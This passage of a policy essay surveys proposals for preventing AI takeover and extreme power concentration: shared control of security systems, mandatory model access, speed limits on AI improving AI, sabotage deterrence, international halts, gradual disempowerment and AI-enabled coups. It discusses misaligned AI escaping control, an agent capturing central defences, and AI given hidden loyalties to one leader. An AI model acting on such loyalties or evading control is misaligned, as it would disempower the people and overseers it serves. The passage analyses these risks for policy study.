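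Drexler doesn't claim to have solved this problem. He writes that impartial AI security raises questions about policing, how firmly a constitutional order should be entrenched, and how far different legal systems could coexist. He also leaves open how the world would establish such security. He doesn't say who would decide what counts as a threat, what would happen to a country that refused inspection, or how people could change the rules once the system was strong enough to enforce them against everyone.

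Dividing control could reduce the danger. Suppose five groups of countries share the system, and each has an independent 10% chance of backing an abuse of it and a 10% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

| Who must agree before the system uses force | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| One group, which controls the system alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
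| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, but only if the groups are independent. If three formed an alliance, they would control everything. If all five relied on the same AI to tell them what was happening, one error or deception could mislead every group at once. Voting also takes time, and an attack by a superintelligent agent might leave little. The groups could approve some responses in advance, but the system would then use force without anyone approving it at the time.

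Dividing control makes the singleton less like a dictatorship, but it is still a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, which includes a democratic world republic. The system might also have a narrower role than a world government, with power over weapons but not taxes, schools or religion. Keeping it to that role would be a political task, and the history of emergency powers gives some reason to worry that the role would expand.

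### The alternative of one trusted AI

Many people who worry about superintelligence have hoped for a different solution, in which one extremely powerful AI with good values takes control of the world and looks after it. Drexler raises three objections: nobody could define human values in a way people generally accepted, nobody could build a system people would trust to run the world, and powerful governments would probably act to stop any attempt to take control, whether open or secret.

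Someone who favoured a single trusted AI could reply that Drexler's plan runs into milder versions of the same problems. People would have to agree on what counts as a threat, trust the services that watched for it, and persuade powerful governments to accept a system that could stop their armies. Drexler is right that physical security requires less agreement than a complete account of human values, because nearly everyone wants protection from plagues and killer drones. But governments might oppose an unbeatable security system almost as fiercely as they would an AI ruler.

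The better reply is that people have to get a trusted AI right only once, while defences have to hold every year. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trusted AI turns out to be misaligned, and a 1% chance each year that a hostile agent breaks through the defences. The chance of at least one breach exceeds 20% after 23 years and reaches 63% after a century.

This comparison treats both failures as equally bad, which they probably aren't. A breach might cause a terrible attack that people survive, and the yearly risk could then fall as they repaired the weakness. If the AI in charge of the world had the wrong values, nobody could correct it. The case for the trusted AI therefore depends on being very sure of its values before giving it power, and on breaches of the defences being mostly fatal. A single breach could be fatal if the defence system was under central control, because an agent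 that captured it would gain the surveillance and weapons that people had built to stop it.

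## Keeping capability spread out, and the dangers of a world with many AIs

Defences are more likely to hold if no AI gets far ahead. The four main proposals for preventing such a lead are sharing the leader's best models, slowing the rate at which AI improves AI, threatening to sabotage any project that pulls far ahead, and agreeing not to build superintelligence. As of early December 2026, none of them is law.

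### Shared models that obey the law

Cotra proposes a rule that AI companies sell access to every model they use internally. This would help governments as well as competitors, because a government could use the leading company's best model to look for weaknesses in its own defences.

Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to follow the law instead of the company, and to set up internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. She worries that if the army and the police depended on one company's AI, and that AI were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents.

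A third party would have to check that companies followed both rules. It would need to know which models each company's staff used and how the company had trained them. Even then, a company could offer its best model at a price nobody would pay, or call it unfinished while its own researchers relied on it.

Selling every model also means selling dangerous ones. If a model could find flaws in hospital software, criminals could buy it as soon as the hospitals could. A company that thought its model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it internally. That might be the rule's most useful effect, because the company couldn't get ahead by using a model that nobody else had seen. But its researchers also couldn't use the model to fix the hospitals' software.

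Training AI to obey the law protects people better against a chief executive than against a government that can change the law. One reader of Cotra's article thought governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, at least in part. A president might then have a lot of control over what the models learn to value.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the whole industry down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with AI's capabilities. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly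 because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

The speed limit is most directly relevant to preventing a runaway lead. It would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. Anthropic has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

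The effect of a wait depends on how long a round of improvement takes without the wait. Suppose each round doubles capability and takes a month, and every company has to follow the same rule.

| Wait after each round | Length of a round | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 8 times |
| 14 days | About 1.5 months | 4 times |
| 60 days | 3 months | 2 times |
| 90 days | 4 months | 1.7 times |

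Even Anthropic's short wait would halve the advantage in this example. But if the wait applies only to much stronger models, a company could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. It could also keep improving the software around an old model. Regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't tune their models to score low on, and today's benchmarks aren't good enough for that.

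Existing law covers little of Amodei's plan beyond its least restrictive part. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it does not limit how fast AI may improve AI. At the federal level, the companies have mostly made promises. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that their executives and President Trump signed on September 29. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

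Some people who want a slowdown think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

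The short lead is a problem for the plan. Chinese companies' best open-weight models trail by roughly four months, so two 60-day waits would use up the lead if those companies kept their current pace. They might slow down a little, though, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

### Threatening to sabotage a runaway project

A government can't regulate AI projects in rival countries, but it can threaten to sabotage them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with hacking and, if that failed, attack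 the data centres. Each government would expect this and so wouldn't try for dominance. Rivals would enforce the arrangement themselves, without a treaty.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* why a rival might attack. They start from the belief, held by many supporters of an American race to superintelligence, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to include the ability to disable opponents' nuclear weapons. An opponent that believed this might prefer a limited attack to waiting.

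Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's project will leave it defenceless. Sabotage would halve that chance but bring a 5% risk of nuclear war. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, sabotage lowers the total danger from 30% to about 20%.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a significant risk of such a war. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. The leader might hide its project, but that is hard when it needs enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rivals might think they could still win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military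 conflict.

Timing is the weakest part of this kind of deterrence. Saboteurs have to act after the danger becomes clear but before the project succeeds. If an internal model became eight times as capable in three months, they might have only a few weeks to act, and the company's public models might look ordinary throughout. Sytsma's simulations favoured early action against a self-reinforcing lead, but that is also when a government could most easily mistake a commercial project for a bid for domination. Sabotage might delay the project by only a few months, because the researchers would still know what they had learned.

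### An agreed halt to superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The usual objection is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would cheat whatever the others did. A country that cheated would win if the others stopped, and it would still be better off cheating if they cheated too.

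Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma instead, in which a country wants to stop as long as its rival stops too. They illustrate this with these values for each country.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth $10p$ on average, and racing is worth $2p+(1-p)$. Holding back is better if $p$ is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even rather poor inspections might give enough reassurance.

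Much depends on the 2 in the table, which is the value of racing against a rival that holds back. If that value were 9.9, a country would have to be 91% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the country would always race. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because a successful race could still lead to war, an AI that nobody controls, or a few officials with the power to end democracy at home. These are good reasons, but a government confident of avoiding all three would set it much higher.

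They also describe a case in which a government would race to build superintelligence despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. A government that cares above all about national survival would go ahead. It would stop only if an agreement reduced its fear of China enough.

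Inspections can also fail by revealing too much, because inspectors checking that a country isn't training a forbidden AI might have to enter data centres that also run its military software. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable, because building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because the strongest AI now comes from companies that train each model as a product, and a satellite can't show whether the next model will stop short of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make inspectors' work harder.

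Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a halt. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary, since a rational government would have little reason to cheat. They may be right about governments that see the danger as they do, but a treaty would also have to hold if one government concluded the danger had passed.

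### How afraid governments would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a halt would serve a country's own interests. Their model has a leader and a follower, and each either races or pauses for maximum safety. The main variables are:

- $\Delta$, the leader's advantage in capability.
- $W$, the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
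- $C$, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- $\sigma$, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}$$

A country that races while the other pauses improves its odds, but its AI stays under control only with probability $s$. Roussel and colleagues set $s$ at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe, on the basis of expert surveys. If its rival is pausing, a country does best to pause too when

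$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

where $q$ is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and $\sigma$ is 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost of losing control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 50% | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other, otherwise both race |
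| 50% | Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Both race |
| 88% | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 88% | Above 3.6 | Both pause |

Evenly matched countries can therefore agree to pause if they think losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Lowering $W$ to 0.7 or raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 reduces this threshold to about 0.8. Governments should find a pause easier to accept if they doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, or that anyone knows how to build it.

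Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race is strongest when countries are evenly matched, but their formulas give a slightly different result. When countries are exactly equal, racing is the only stable outcome if the cost is below 1.6. That limit rises to 3.1 when the leader has a 79% chance of winning, because the follower has much more to gain from cheating. So in this model, equal countries need less fear to agree on a halt than a leader and a follower some way behind do.

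The model makes pausing look rather attractive. In the model, a country that pauses can still win the race, and its AI is then perfectly safe, which no real halt could guarantee. The model also treats each country as a single rational decision-maker that chooses only once. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and some of it has not lasted, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

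### Close rivals and time for safety

A company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety. A three-month lead lets it test a suspicious model for three months without falling behind, while a two-week lead allows only two weeks of testing. Cotra therefore sees a conflict between keeping several companies close in capability and reducing the risk of AI takeover. When companies are close, it is harder for one of them to dominate the world, but each has less time to make sure its own AI is under control.

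Having more competitors also creates more chances for a mistake. Suppose each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one company proceeds with a dangerous model is 10% if a single company is far ahead, but 34% if four are equally advanced.

An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Roussel and colleagues build on, suggests that competitors take more risks when they know too much about one another's progress. Ideally, then, inspectors should report whether a rival is keeping the rules without revealing how close it is to winning.

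A large lead does not guarantee safety either, because the leading company may use the time to get further ahead. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices, and thinks the leader has the most influence over the others. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Other companies may not do the same, and nothing obliges Anthropic to keep doing it.

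If every company had to wait 60 days, the conflict would ease, because none would lose its place by waiting and even companies that are exactly level would get 60 days for testing. This is the best argument for putting the wait into law. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait may simply help OpenAI. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the conflict would remain between the two countries. Their governments have taken only small steps so far, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

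### Why many AIs could be worse than one

Even if all this worked, it would leave a world with many powerful AIs and no one in charge of them. Bostrom has long argued that a singleton could solve problems that such a world could not. For example, suppose ten powers share the world, and each can take a shortcut that gains it 3 points but takes 1 point from every power, including itself. Each power gains a net 2 points by taking the shortcut, whatever the others do, but if they all take it, each loses 7 points overall. A single ruler would weigh the gain of 3 against the total loss of 10 and not take the shortcut.

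Competition could also favour the most ruthless systems. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection may act on AI as it does on animals, because companies keep and copy the systems that perform best. If companies that let AI run everything made up 1% of the economy and grew by 50% a year, while the rest kept people in charge and grew by 10%, the first group would be as large as the second after about 15 years. This wouldn't require any AI to plan a takeover. Governments could forbid such companies, but a country that did so might lose ground to one that didn't.

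Millidge replies that having many AI systems makes it possible to correct errors, whereas nobody could correct a singleton with the wrong values. If one hospital's AI recommends a harmful treatment, another hospital's results may reveal the error, and patients can go elsewhere.

Which side is right depends largely on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose every powerful AI has an independent 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If one AI rules the world, the chance of a permanent disaster is 10%. If ten share power equally, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that most of them are. Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one if taking over requires most of the world's power, but much more dangerous if any one of them could kill everybody with an engineered disease. Having ten AIs also loses most of its advantage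 if they are closely related versions of the same model.

People can sometimes solve shared problems without a single ruler. Nearly every country has stopped making the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, under a treaty that left their governments in place. But substitutes for those chemicals were fairly cheap, and there may be no cheap substitute for the most powerful AI.

### Losing control without a takeover

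*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI sought power or pulled ahead. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because institutions need their work and taxes. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A government funded by taxes on wages needs people who are healthy and educated enough to work.

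AI could remove that need. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Students would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, making people even harder to employ. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. If voters tried to protect their jobs, the companies that had gained most from AI could use some of their wealth to change the law and public opinion.

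In the milder version, people remain rich but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Someone whose income doubled while the price of land rose tenfold could afford only a fifth as much land as before. Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent either outcome, because both could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

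*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI will keep progressing uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and political stability. Millions of people who had lost their incomes might strike, riot or elect a government that banned AI. Such resistance would be most effective while the economy still needed workers.

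*Gradual Disempowerment* identifies pressures that already exist, but it doesn't show that they are strong enough to overcome democratic resistance. Keeping capability spread out would not relieve these pressures, and fierce competition between many AI companies could even make them worse. People would need other protection, such as a share in owning AI or laws that reserve certain decisions for humans.

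### A few people with obedient AI

Dictators have always depended on officers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or reveal a plot. So they often choose loyal subordinates over capable ones, and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that AI could help dictators escape this problem by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

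Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to keep a secret, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The coup then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI did most of the work and the plotters needed only 20 people, that chance would be 82%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three main dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to that leader. Someone could give an AI a hidden loyalty that its other users don't know about. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI good enough at planning or hacking to help them seize power. Better alignment methods do little to prevent these, because in each case the AI does what somebody intended.

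*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If there were a 50% chance of both, the overall chance of reaching this outcome that way would be about 11.5%. In many of the other futures, people might lose control to the AI itself.

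Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes involving the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The 23% figure rests almost entirely on judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. Breaking a guess into parts can reveal inconsistencies, but the parts are still guesses. The cut-off of 25 people also affects the result. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no number and instead defines such concentration as a small group disempowering most people in a way that entrenches itself. A ruling party of 500 could meet that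 definition but would not count towards the 23%.

Power today is neither held by one group nor evenly spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company as much as 1%, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. To dominate the world, a small group would need AI to change this distribution enormously, or would have to take over an already powerful state.

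The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total because it shows a problem with most plans for keeping capability spread out. Cotra's rules and Amodei's speed limit would restrain companies, but governments would have to enforce them. A president with the power to approve or block models could help an allied company get ahead of its competitors, then use its AI against parliament and the courts. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several bodies the means to prevent a coup. Courts, legislators and opposition parties would be much harder to push aside if they had AI as good as the president's.
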